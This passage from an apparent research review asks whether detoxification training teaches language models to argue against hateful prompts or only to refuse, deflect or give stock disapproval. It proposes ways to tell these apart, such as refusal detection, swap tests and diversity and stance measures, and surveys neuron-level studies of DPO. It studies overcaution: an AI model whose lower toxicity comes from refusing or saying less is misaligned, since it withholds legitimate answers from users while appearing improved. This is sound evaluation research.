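The training and test data also differ. The training data, DIALOCONAN, covers hate against six groups in conversations of several turns, while the test data, RealToxicityPrompts, contains single sentences from the web, many of them toxic for other reasons. The insult to Joanna, for instance, isn't about any of the six groups. This makes the reduction in toxicity more impressive, because it extended beyond the kind of hate used in training. But the models may have had no relevant counter-argument for many of the prompts, so the test only partly shows whether they learned to argue.

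The researchers didn't measure refusals or relevance to the prompt, and they don't report the length, fluency or variety of the replies. The thesis slides use a question about where to buy a can of coke to illustrate needless refusal, but all the test prompts for toxicity were toxic, so the experiment couldn't show whether training made this problem worse. DanielSc4 has published the adapters for RedPajama, so others could still investigate some of these questions without repeating the training, by generating and judging new replies to hateful and harmless prompts.

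### Research since 2023

No replication seems to have appeared, either on the same models or on newer and larger ones. Scalena and colleagues planned to locate toxic words in the models' replies and test whether the words' position was related to the sharp dependence on parts of the prompt. If it was, they thought controlling how models distribute importance might make detoxification faster or more effective. That analysis would also help show whether the low entropy at the start of a reply was related to toxicity.

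The closest attribution studies leave the same gap. Wu and colleagues examined only instruction tuning and encouraged others to apply their methods to models trained with RLHF. The 2026 study of agents tracked total reliance on the prompt during training, but its tasks involved choosing actions rather than responding to hate speech. A useful replication could combine the measures from these studies with a fixed set of replies and an ordinary fine-tuning control, so that differences in wording or further training aren't mistaken for differences in how the model uses the prompt.

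## Telling engagement from restriction in the replies

Attribution entropy, which Scalena and colleagues measured, can't show whether a model has learned to argue or to say less. The replies are more direct evidence, and anyone who can run the model can collect them.

### Sorting the replies

A researcher can compare a model before and after training in five steps:

1. Give both versions the same hateful prompts and sample several replies to each, with the same limit on length.
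2. Mix the replies together, so that readers see each prompt and reply but not which version wrote it.
3. Mark the toxic replies, including polite agreement with the prompt.
4. Sort the rest into refusals, changes of subject, stock disapproval and specific answers. A refusal whose reason disputes the claim counts as a specific answer, with a separate note that the model declined.
5. Measure length, diversity, relevance and stance toward the prompt.

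Empty replies and requests blocked by a provider's safety filter count as refusals, because leaving them out would overstate how often a model engages. In Li and colleagues' study of refusals, such filters blocked 2% of requests.

People can read a sample of the replies. With one reply to each of 400 prompts, the 95% margin of error is at most five percentage points for the share of replies in any category, and at most about seven for the difference between two versions of the model. This sample is large enough to detect that a model has begun to refuse 40% of prompts, but not that refusals have risen from 3% to 6%. Extra replies to the same prompt add less information than replies to new prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be similar.

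### Splitting the drop in toxicity

Suppose a model answers every prompt and is toxic 22% of the time. After training, version A refuses 40% of prompts, chosen at random, and otherwise behaves as before, so it is toxic in 0.60 × 22% = 13.2% of cases. Version B refuses nothing and is toxic 13% of the time. The two toxicity rates are almost equal, although the answers A still gives are toxic as often as before training.

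In general, let r be the share of replies that are refusals and q the share of the other replies that are toxic. If refusals are never toxic, overall toxicity is

T = (1 − r)q

With 0 for the original model and 1 for the trained one, the drop in toxicity splits into two parts:

T_0 − T_1 = (r_1 − r_0)(q_0 + q_1)/2 + (q_0 − q_1)(1 − (r_0 + r_1)/2)

The first part comes from more refusals and the second from less toxic answers. Averaging the old and new values avoids having to decide which change happened first. The table adds a version C that changes in both ways.

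| | Original | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Toxic share of the other replies | 22% | 22% | 13% | 16.25% |
| Toxic share of all replies | 22% | 13.2% | 13% | 13% |
| Drop from refusals (points) | – | 8.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Drop from better answers (points) | – | 0 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

These numbers are invented, but fine-tuning reduced RedPajama's toxicity by a similar amount in one of Scalena and colleagues' comparisons. Without refusal rates, we can't tell which of the three ways produced that drop.

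The formula can mislead when applied to totals if a model refuses selectively. Suppose the original model always gives toxic replies to the same 22 of 100 prompts. The new version refuses 40 prompts, including 20 of those 22, and answers the rest exactly as before. Only two of its 60 answers are toxic, so q falls from 22% to 3.3%. The formula then attributes 14.9 of the 20 points to better answers, even though none of those 60 answers has changed.

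The remedy is to compare the versions prompt by prompt. Here, 20 of the 22 prompts that used to draw abuse now draw a refusal, so refusals explain the whole drop. When replies vary from one sample to the next, the researcher can apply the formula to each prompt and average the results. If the new version refuses a prompt every time, there are no answers to compare, and the drop for that prompt is due entirely to refusals. The comparison requires more than one reply per prompt, because a prompt that drew an abusive reply once may draw a harmless one the next time, even from an unchanged model.

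Refusal is only one form of restriction. Version B refuses nothing, but it could have learned to change the subject. To count such replies too, the researcher can replace r with n, the share of all replies that are non-toxic and don't engage. The toxic share of the remaining replies is then t/(t + e), where t is the share of all replies that are toxic and e the share that are non-toxic and engage. If t and e fall by the same proportion, this ratio doesn't change, and the whole drop in toxicity comes from restriction.

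### Detecting refusals

The simplest way to find refusals automatically is to search for typical phrases. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used six: "i cannot", "unable to answer", "as an ai", "inappropriate", "language model" and "respectful". This kind of search is easy to run and reproduce, but it ignores context. One of their hits was a sentence by someone who feared being caught in a lie and so "cannot hide my true feelings". Counter-narratives would cause more such errors. For example, "Let's stay respectful: most people on a work visa can't claim benefits" would match the list, even though it disputes the claim it is replying to.

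Phrase lists also miss refusals, and they go out of date. Li and colleagues found that 10% of refusals never directly said the model wouldn't do what the user asked. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A search for "I'm sorry" would have found most refusals by the older models and hardly any by the newer ones, so refusals could appear to have declined.

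A missed refusal is counted as a harmless answer, so it distorts more than the refusal rate. If a phrase list found only half of version A's refusals, the measured refusal rate would be 20%, and the toxic share of the replies counted as answers would be 13.2/80, or 16.5%. More than half of the drop in toxicity would then seem to come from better answers.

The alternative is to have a language model judge each reply. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) uses this method because phrase lists can't reliably catch replies that deflect the question or omit information. But judges make different mistakes. Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's labels with human labels on 100 replies, 77 of which didn't comply with the request. The last five rows of the table cover only those 77. Kappa corrects for chance agreement.

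| Judge's decision | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model complied | 95% | 0.86 |
| Whether it refused explicitly | 99% | 0.88 |
| Whether it offered another topic or task | 96% | 0.92 |
| Whether it stated a general moral principle | 96% | 0.65 |
| Whether it provided a substantive alternative | 83% | 0.61 |
| Whether it suggested a morally better course | 81% | 0.59 |

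GPT-5.5 was good at recognizing refusals but less reliable at identifying what else they contained. The human annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on these features, so vague categories don't explain the lower reliability. Raw agreement isn't enough to measure reliability. Statements of principle, for example, were so rare that a judge could agree with the annotators on most replies by answering "no" every time.

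These weaker decisions matter most for counter-narratives. A reply that states a general moral principle is close to stock disapproval, and a refusal that also argues against the prompt would probably count as providing a substantive alternative. A judge could therefore measure the refusal rate accurately and still confuse engagement with restriction.

The choice of judge also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 found only six of the 20 suggestions of a better course that people had marked, and labelled the others as offers or provision of an alternative, but it agreed with people perfectly on general moral principles. Some judges also decline to classify some replies, as GPT-5.5 did with about 0.5% of those in the full study. For hateful prompts, a sensible approach is to use the judge on all replies and have people check a sample from each of its categories, including specific answers.

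### Length and boilerplate

Shao and colleagues are among the few researchers who checked whether a less toxic model had started to say less. They had a language model rewrite hateful texts in milder words with roughly the same meaning, while a second model helped identify toxic wording to avoid. They then fine-tuned several models on 640 of the rewritten texts, without using counter-narratives or reinforcement learning.

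For GPT2-XL, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18% on the kinds of hate the training texts covered. The researchers then examined 63,625 continuations from each version.

| Length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 723 (1.1%) | 1,073 (1.7%) |
| 1–10 tokens | 2,182 (3.4%) | 4,713 (7.4%) |
| More than 10 tokens | 60,720 (95.4%) | 57,839 (90.9%) |
| Average length | 17.85 tokens | 16.42 tokens |

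The average length fell by only 8%, but the share of empty or very short texts nearly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.1%. The test capped continuations at 20 tokens, so it couldn't show whether paragraph-length texts had become shorter.

Whether the extra short texts explain the drop in toxicity depends on which texts they replaced. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a 54% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that about 3.1% were toxic, and the later figure of 18% would mean about 0.8%. Toxic continuations would then have fallen by 2.3 percentage points, while short ones rose by 4.5. The short texts could account for the whole drop if they mostly replaced toxic ones, but if they replaced texts at random, they would have removed only about 5% of the toxic ones. The estimate is rough because prompts differ in how much abuse they attract, but it shows that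 a small change in average length doesn't rule out restriction.

The researchers searched the replies for six stock refusal phrases, read the hits, and judged all of them to be false positives. This is good evidence that the model didn't learn the usual refusals, but the search would have missed any phrase that wasn't on the list.

Other results suggest that the model became more repetitive. The number of distinct three-word sequences, relative to length, fell from 0.46 to 0.22. Shao and colleagues attribute the decline to milder vocabulary. But the variety of single words fell by 38%, compared with 52% for three-word sequences, and one might expect the opposite if the model had mainly stopped using certain words. The rewritten training texts weren't the obvious cause either, since their three-word sequences were slightly more varied than those of the originals. The researchers list more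 conservative or template-like output as a possible side effect of strong detoxification. Counting the most frequent sentences in the output, without a prepared list, would help to settle this.

### The swap test

The swap test pairs each reply with a different hateful statement. A reader who doesn't know which pairs are original then judges whether the reply fits. The results can be compared with Chung and colleagues' check of the CONAN dataset, in which annotators rarely found a clear connection in randomly matched pairs.

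The other statement determines how strict the test is. The table shows three replies to the claim that migrants only come for the benefits, placed under two other statements.

| Reply | Under "Women can't drive" | Under "Migrants are all criminals" |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Fits | Fits |
| "That's a harmful stereotype about migrants." | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| "Most people on a work visa can't claim benefits." | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

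Replacing the original statement with one about another group detects a refusal, but not stock disapproval with the group's name filled in. Replacing it with a different claim about the same group detects both. Researchers should therefore use both kinds of replacement and report the results separately.

Raters may be generous and say that almost anything fits. A stricter version shows them one reply and k statements, and asks which statement the model was answering. If raters recognize the right statement for a share s of replies and guess at random for the rest, the share of correct choices is

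c = s + (1 − s)/k

which gives

s = (c − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k)

With four statements and 70% correct choices, s is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. A model that gives the same refusal to everything would average 25% correct choices, so s would be zero.

The swap test can produce both false positives and false negatives. "I won't discuss whether migrants come for the benefits" passes because it fits only one statement, but it doesn't answer that statement. An abusive reply that repeats the claim would also pass. Some good arguments would fail because they apply to many prompts. For example, pointing out that one person's behavior isn't evidence about millions of others is a reasonable answer to most generalizations. The test measures whether a reply depends on the prompt, so it can show engagement only when combined with a check for toxicity and stance.

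### Continuity in the InstructGPT ratings

Some of the earliest human ratings on this question don't fit the idea that reinforcement learning restricts a model while supervised training teaches it to engage. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate continuations of 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The continuations came from three models with 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, which added reinforcement learning from human preferences to the supervised version. Raters judged how toxic each continuation was, both in itself and relative to the prompt, and how well it followed from the prompt. They also indicated which continuation they preferred.

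The supervised model was the least toxic of the three, but it also had the lowest continuity, and raters liked its output least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have produced very short or degenerate texts. If so, supervised fine-tuning made the model say less, and reinforcement learning partly reversed this. Raters in the Quark study likewise saw no loss of relevance after reinforcement learning.

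InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful output, but about as toxic without that request. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic output, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3. The model seems to have learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. The reward was consistent with this, since the researchers had told the people comparing replies for training to put helpfulness first.

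The ratings have limited bearing on counter-narratives because the supervised model had learned from demonstrations of ordinary tasks, such as writing and answering questions, not from replies to hate. High continuity doesn't establish engagement either, because a text that carries on the abuse also continues a hateful prompt very well. The study does show that neither method automatically leads to either outcome.

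### Diversity within and across prompts

If a model has learned a few safe replies, its output should become less varied. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured output diversity after supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, using versions of LLaMA 7B that summarized texts or followed instructions. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, then measured per-input diversity by comparing outputs for the same input and across-input diversity by comparing one output from each input.

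They used three measures for both. The first counts distinct word sequences and corrects for length. The second computes an embedding for each whole text and calculates how far apart the texts are in meaning. The third uses a classifier to find pairs of sentences that contradict or imply each other.

RLHF produced much less varied outputs than supervised fine-tuning for the same input. The difference across inputs was smaller and appeared only on some measures. The across-input result is more relevant here because it suggests that RLHF models write somewhat similar text whatever the input. Low per-input diversity alone doesn't indicate restriction, since a model that always answers the claim about benefits with the remark about work visas is still giving a specific reply.

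Comparing the diversity of replies within prompts and across prompts gives a rough automatic version of the swap test. Suppose identical replies have a distance of 0 and different replies a distance of 1. A model that picks one of four stock replies at random, whatever the prompt, has an average distance of 0.75 both within and across prompts, so the gap is 0. A model with one specific argument per prompt has an average distance of 0 within prompts and 1 across them, so the gap is 1. As in the easier form of the swap test, a stock reply can pass as specific if the group's name is inserted into it.

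Measuring diversity is also of little use unless the texts are good. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only variety among outputs of acceptable quality. They sampled and ran 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on every test.

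By this standard, models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO were more diverse than those with only supervised fine-tuning, but they were less diverse when only acceptable programs were compared. Suppose the supervised model writes 12 acceptable programs out of 32, nine of them different, and the other model writes 28, of which 14 are different. The second model produces more distinct acceptable programs, but they are a smaller share of its acceptable programs.

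Shypula and colleagues' programming measure counts a pair with one working and one broken program as different, which may affect the size of this result. A model with 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, while one with 32 identical working programs would score 0. Their creative-writing measure doesn't have this problem, because a pair scores low if either text is poor. Preference-trained models also scored higher than supervised ones on that measure, with a language model judging both quality and similarity.

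The same approach would work for replies to hate. The researcher would count how many different arguments a model makes per prompt, using only replies that are non-toxic and engage with the prompt. Refusals would not count, however varied their wording, and neither would abuse. Excluding abuse matters because there are many ways to insult someone, so removing insults can lower ordinary measures of diversity even if the remaining replies are as varied as before.

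*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) suggests that training data can matter more than the method. The researchers followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. The table shows how each stage changed diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

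| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity in both versions that had it, Think and Instruct. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's data came from a wider range of sources. Developers started Instruct's supervised training from Think, so the two aren't independent, but Instruct regained some of the diversity that Think had lost. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all its diversity, though it was much less accurate.

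These results don't contradict Kirk and colleagues, because the rewards were different. Most of the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 rewarded answers that a program could check, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. A classifier that scores bland replies higher might narrow the model's output much more. The finding about sources is a warning for counter-narrative fine-tuning, since GPT-2 drafted much of Multi-Target CONAN and only a small group of people wrote and edited DIALOCONAN.

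Karouzos and colleagues also separated the drop in diversity caused by losing wrong answers from the drop caused by narrowing among correct ones. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop remained when they compared only correct outputs, but on one programming test less than 10% did. A drop in diversity after detoxification could likewise come mostly from the loss of abuse or mostly from a narrowing of harmless replies.

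Their creative writing results show why counting words isn't enough. In the Think version, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied. A detoxified model could likewise vary the wording of stock disapproval, calling one remark "a harmful generalization" and the next "an unfair stereotype".

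### Stance toward the prompt

A reply can be polite, relevant and original and still agree with the hateful statement. Shao and colleagues' method carries this risk because it preserves the meaning of hateful texts. One of their rewritten training examples replaced a slur for Jews but kept the claim that Jews had taken control. After training, a LLaMA2 model continued a hostile statement about women who sleep with trans women with "that's how I see it". Such text may pass a toxicity classifier, and it would also pass the swap test if the reply repeated enough of the prompt.

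*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures stance numerically to test whether language models change people's opinions when they edit posts about subjects such as feminism, abortion and gun control. For each topic, the researchers built five classifiers that compare a text's embedding with the average embeddings of texts that people had labelled as for or against. Each classifier scores the text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the researchers averaged these scores, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. After removing refusals, they subtracted the original post's score from the edited version's score.

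Even when instructed to keep the meaning of posts, the models shifted their stance in consistent directions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts about feminism more favorable on average. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, but tended to make other people's posts about it more negative. Asking a model for its opinion of a group is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the stance of its replies.

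To adapt this to hateful prompts, a researcher could score both the prompt and the reply on the same topic. If the prompt scores 0.1 on support for immigration and the reply scores 0.8, the reply probably disputes the prompt. A reply that scores 0.2 probably agrees with it, however polite it is. Scores near 0.5 are ambiguous because they could come from a balanced answer, a change of subject or an uncertain classifier, so the researcher has to remove refusals and off-topic replies first.

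The method needs labelled texts for each topic, and its scores depend on how closely a reply resembles those texts. It could therefore misclassify counter-narratives, which often quote the claim they reject. For example, "Migrants aren't parasites" shares most of its words with the insult. A researcher could first test the classifiers on the expert replies in CONAN, nearly all of which should be classified as opposing the statements they answer. A judge that reads the prompt and reply together may handle quotation better, but it needs the same check.

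## What changes inside the network

Testing a model's replies can show that it has begun to argue or refuse, but not how training caused the change. To study how, researchers compare the model's weights and internal activity before and after training. The most detailed studies of toxicity examine direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts. No published study seems to have made this comparison for counter-narrative fine-tuning.

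### How an MLP layer works

These language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, or list of numbers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. In this model, the vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Each layer adds to the vector, so it is a running representation of the text so far.

A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Each MLP in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron i has two vectors of its own, a key k_i and a value v_i. The MLP works in three steps:

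1. Each neuron compares the current representation x with its key. The result is its activation, m_i = g(k_i · x). The dot product k_i · x is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and the function g turns negative results into small numbers near zero.
2. The neuron multiplies its value vector by its activation.
3. The MLP adds the results from all its neurons, Σ_i m_i v_i, to x.

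After the last layer, the model compares x with a vector e_w for every token w in its vocabulary, and the closest matches become the most likely next tokens. Apart from its effect on later layers, neuron i multiplies the weight of token w by exp(m_i e_w · v_i). Suppose e_w · v_i is 2 for a swear word. An activation of 1 multiplies the word's weight by 7.4, while an activation of 0.2 multiplies it by only 1.5. Lowering the activation can therefore make a model swear less without changing the value vector that promotes swearing.

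### Toxicity probes and activation patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal representations. Lee and colleagues trained one on 561,808 online comments with labels for toxicity. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's vectors over all the tokens. In its usual form, such a probe calculates

P(toxic) = σ(w · x̄ + b)

where x̄ is the average vector, σ is the logistic function, and training sets w and b. The vector w then points in the direction that best separates toxic from non-toxic text.

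The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments held back for testing. This shows that the representations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it when writing. To test that, the researchers subtracted a multiple of w from the last layer while GPT-2 wrote. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction does affect the output.

Many of the neurons whose value vectors were most similar to w promote swear words. Others promote milder terms. One promotes words such as "delusional" and "arrogant", and another promotes words such as "disgrace", "shameful" and "unacceptable". People also use words like these to condemn hate speech, so a probe, like a toxicity classifier, may sometimes mistake counterspeech for toxic speech.

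Activation patching tests whether particular neurons cause a change in behavior. The researcher runs the original model but replaces the activations of chosen neurons with their values from the trained model. The share of the training effect that this reproduces is

(T_original − T_patched) / (T_original − T_trained)

where T is the toxicity score. If the original model scores 0.50, the trained one 0.20 and the patched one 0.44, the chosen neurons account for 0.06/0.30, or 20%, of the drop.

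### GPT-2 after DPO

To make pairs for DPO, Lee and colleagues had GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia. They used the model's most likely continuation as the preferred text and a continuation steered toward the toxicity probe as the rejected one. They then tested the model on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to draw extremely toxic continuations. DPO lowered the average Perspective toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 and raised perplexity on ordinary text slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

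The weights hardly changed. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training was above 0.99 throughout the network, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The toxic value vectors remained, but their activations were lower.

Lee and colleagues explain this as an offset, in which many tiny changes in earlier layers shift the running representation so that it no longer matches the keys of the toxic neurons. Most of the earlier value vectors moved in the opposite direction to this shift. They still produce it because most neurons are inactive on a given prompt, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of zero. If a value vector changes by −0.3 in some direction and its activation is −0.1, the change contributes +0.03 in that direction, and thousands of such contributions add up.

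The toxic vectors still worked. When the researchers reactivated a few of them, toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started.

In one example, GPT-2 originally completed "You are such a piece of" with a swear word. After DPO, it wrote "work" and went on to praise the person's work. The new completion is harmless, but it turns the insult into a compliment without answering it. The model had little chance to do otherwise, because in this test it was continuing a sentence rather than replying to someone.

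### Small shifts across many neurons

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the drop in toxicity the toxic neurons explain. They used GPT-2 medium and three larger models, with the same kind of training pairs and the same 1,199 test prompts. In each model, they took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity probe and replaced their activations with their average activations after DPO. The toxicity scores come from the Detoxify classifier, so they are not comparable with Lee and colleagues' Perspective scores.

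| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of the drop explained | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original with four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity scores, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. A narrower set of only those neurons that clearly promote toxic words accounts for between 0.4% and 19.7%. Lee and colleagues were right that these neurons became less active in GPT-2, but this explains only a small part of the drop.

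The rest of the drop in toxicity came from small shifts in a very large number of neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons pushed the representation less toward toxicity and the others pushed it more, so the drop is the net effect.

A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation m_i times the dot product of its value vector v_i and the probe w, or m_i(v_i · w). Either factor can be positive or negative, so the contribution can decrease in four ways, and Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons into these four groups.

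| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | Toward toxicity | Positive | Falls |
| TN | Toward toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative |
| AP | Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises |
| AN | Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises toward zero |

The AN group is the least intuitive. If v_i · w is −1 and the activation is −0.10, their product is a push of +0.10 toward toxicity. Raising the activation to −0.06 reduces the push to +0.06. In Llama, each group made up about a quarter of the neurons whose push decreased. In GPT-2, where 87% of all neurons had negative activations, AN and TN together made up 90%.

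Patching all four groups reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama, 94% in Gemma, and more than 100% in GPT-2 and Mistral. The figure can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that pushed more toward toxicity after DPO. The groups' effects are also not additive. Patching TP alone produced only 3% of the drop in Llama, but adding AP after the other three lowered the score from 0.391 to 0.278, which is 44% of the drop. Each group's share might have been quite different if the groups had been patched in another order.

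Small changes in weights don't always produce small changes in behavior. According to Yang and colleagues' figures, DPO raised Llama's perplexity on ordinary text from about 7 to about 15.

When the researchers reversed the sign of some of the value vectors of "anti-toxic" neurons (the AP and AN groups), the closest words were swear words, so the original vectors make swearing less likely. These neurons don't contain arguments against hate. Making swearing less likely would help a model produce a refusal, a friendly change of subject or a fact about work visas, and the analysis can't be used to distinguish between these responses.

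In another experiment, Yang and colleagues lowered toxicity scores without any training. They took the difference between the vectors for five swear words and those for "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". They then changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced the push toward the swear words. The resulting toxicity scores were below those for DPO in Gemma and Mistral, and within 0.03 of them in GPT-2 and Llama. The edited models had seen no examples of good replies, so a drop of this size is not evidence that a model has learned to answer hateful prompts.

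All of these measurements concern MLP neurons, but attention also affects toxicity. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, whose output seemed both necessary and sufficient for toxic text. Shifting the output of those heads reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the comparison methods did. An account based only on MLPs is therefore probably incomplete, though this result doesn't show that DPO works by changing the same heads.

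### Toxicity after further fine-tuning

If training leaves toxic abilities in place, later training might bring them out again. *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* tested this by fine-tuning six instruction-tuned models on 15,000 ordinary examples of tasks such as answering questions and summarizing. The table gives the share of toxic outputs on 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts.

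| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, although the training data wasn't meant to contain anything toxic. The exception is Llama-2, whose small decrease could be chance. (The text of the study gives that decrease as 0.1 percentage points, which doesn't match its own table.)

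Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B became almost as toxic as their base versions, as one would expect if instruction tuning had only hidden the toxic behavior. Gemma-2B became much more toxic than its base version, so that can't be the whole explanation. Because the researchers measured only outputs, they can't rule out that the models also became less likely to refuse or began to treat the prompts as text to continue.

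These results also help interpret the comparison by Scalena and colleagues, which lacked a model fine-tuned on ordinary dialogues. If ordinary fine-tuning usually raises toxicity, further training alone probably doesn't explain the drop after counter-narrative fine-tuning, and the content of the replies probably mattered. However, the models and data were different, so these results don't replace the missing control.

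### Whether findings about DPO apply to PPO

DPO and RLHF have the same theoretical objective, including the KL penalty. But PPO, the algorithm that Scalena and colleagues used, trains on replies the model generates during training, whereas DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. The two methods could therefore change the network in different ways.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning and DPO change a network differently. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) examined four models on mathematics problems, before and after reinforcement learning or DPO. It used gradients to estimate how much each connection between parts of the network contributed to the model's answer. The average contribution generally rose after PPO and after GRPO, a related algorithm. On one set of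 problems, judging by the first tenth of a typical answer, it rose by 14% for the PPO model and 19% for a GRPO model. Contributions also tended to spread over more connections. DPO had weaker and less consistent effects.

The pattern is less uniform than the researchers' summary suggests. On a second set of problems, the same GRPO model's average contribution fell at three of the four answer lengths they tested. They also tested only one DPO model. The study gives reason not to assume that PPO works the way DPO does to reduce toxicity, but it can't show how PPO reduces toxicity, since solving equations has little to do with toxic text.

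### How much of the network changes

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept DPO's changes small and spread out. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, point to a different cause. They compared public models before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

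The apparent difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes from the training data. Training on text close to what the model would already write left most weights unchanged with either method.

| Method | Training text | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Selected from the model's own output | 91.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unlike the model's output | 6.8% |
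| DPO | Close to the model's output | 81.4% |
| DPO | Unlike the model's output | 6.8% and 7.7% (two models) |

The KL penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed. In training with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs it had generated itself, and training on such familiar text could explain why the changes they found were tiny.

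The same distinction applies to Scalena and colleagues' models. Counter-narratives written by NGO experts are probably quite unlike a chat model's usual replies, while reinforcement learning uses replies the model has just written. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed more inside the network because of its data, not because it was supervised. The exact percentages don't apply to these models, because they were trained with low-rank adapters, which usually change nearly every weight in a matrix slightly.

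In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) found no clear contrast between the methods. They trained two models on an arithmetic card game, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with PPO, and broke each weight matrix down into directions and their strengths. Both kinds of training rotated the directions by almost the same angles and barely changed the strengths. The preprint still contains the researchers' notes to themselves about unfinished work, so this result needs confirmation. The result also doesn't contradict Mukherjee and colleagues, since very small changes in weights can rotate directions of nearly equal strength.

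### How safety training separates prompts

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) is the closest matched comparison of what different methods do inside a model. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with some text to perform it on. Some combinations were unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They trained the models to answer every unsafe input with the same "null" token, which stood for a refusal. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which combines training on good replies with training against bad ones.

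In this setting, all three methods changed the MLPs in a similar way. The weight changes strongly affected how the model processed unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on safe ones, so its representations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. These clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning.

Other results suggest how restriction might appear inside a network. As training went on, a single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. The output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs, especially after DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the replies, since a model that always refuses can do so without using much detail from the prompt.

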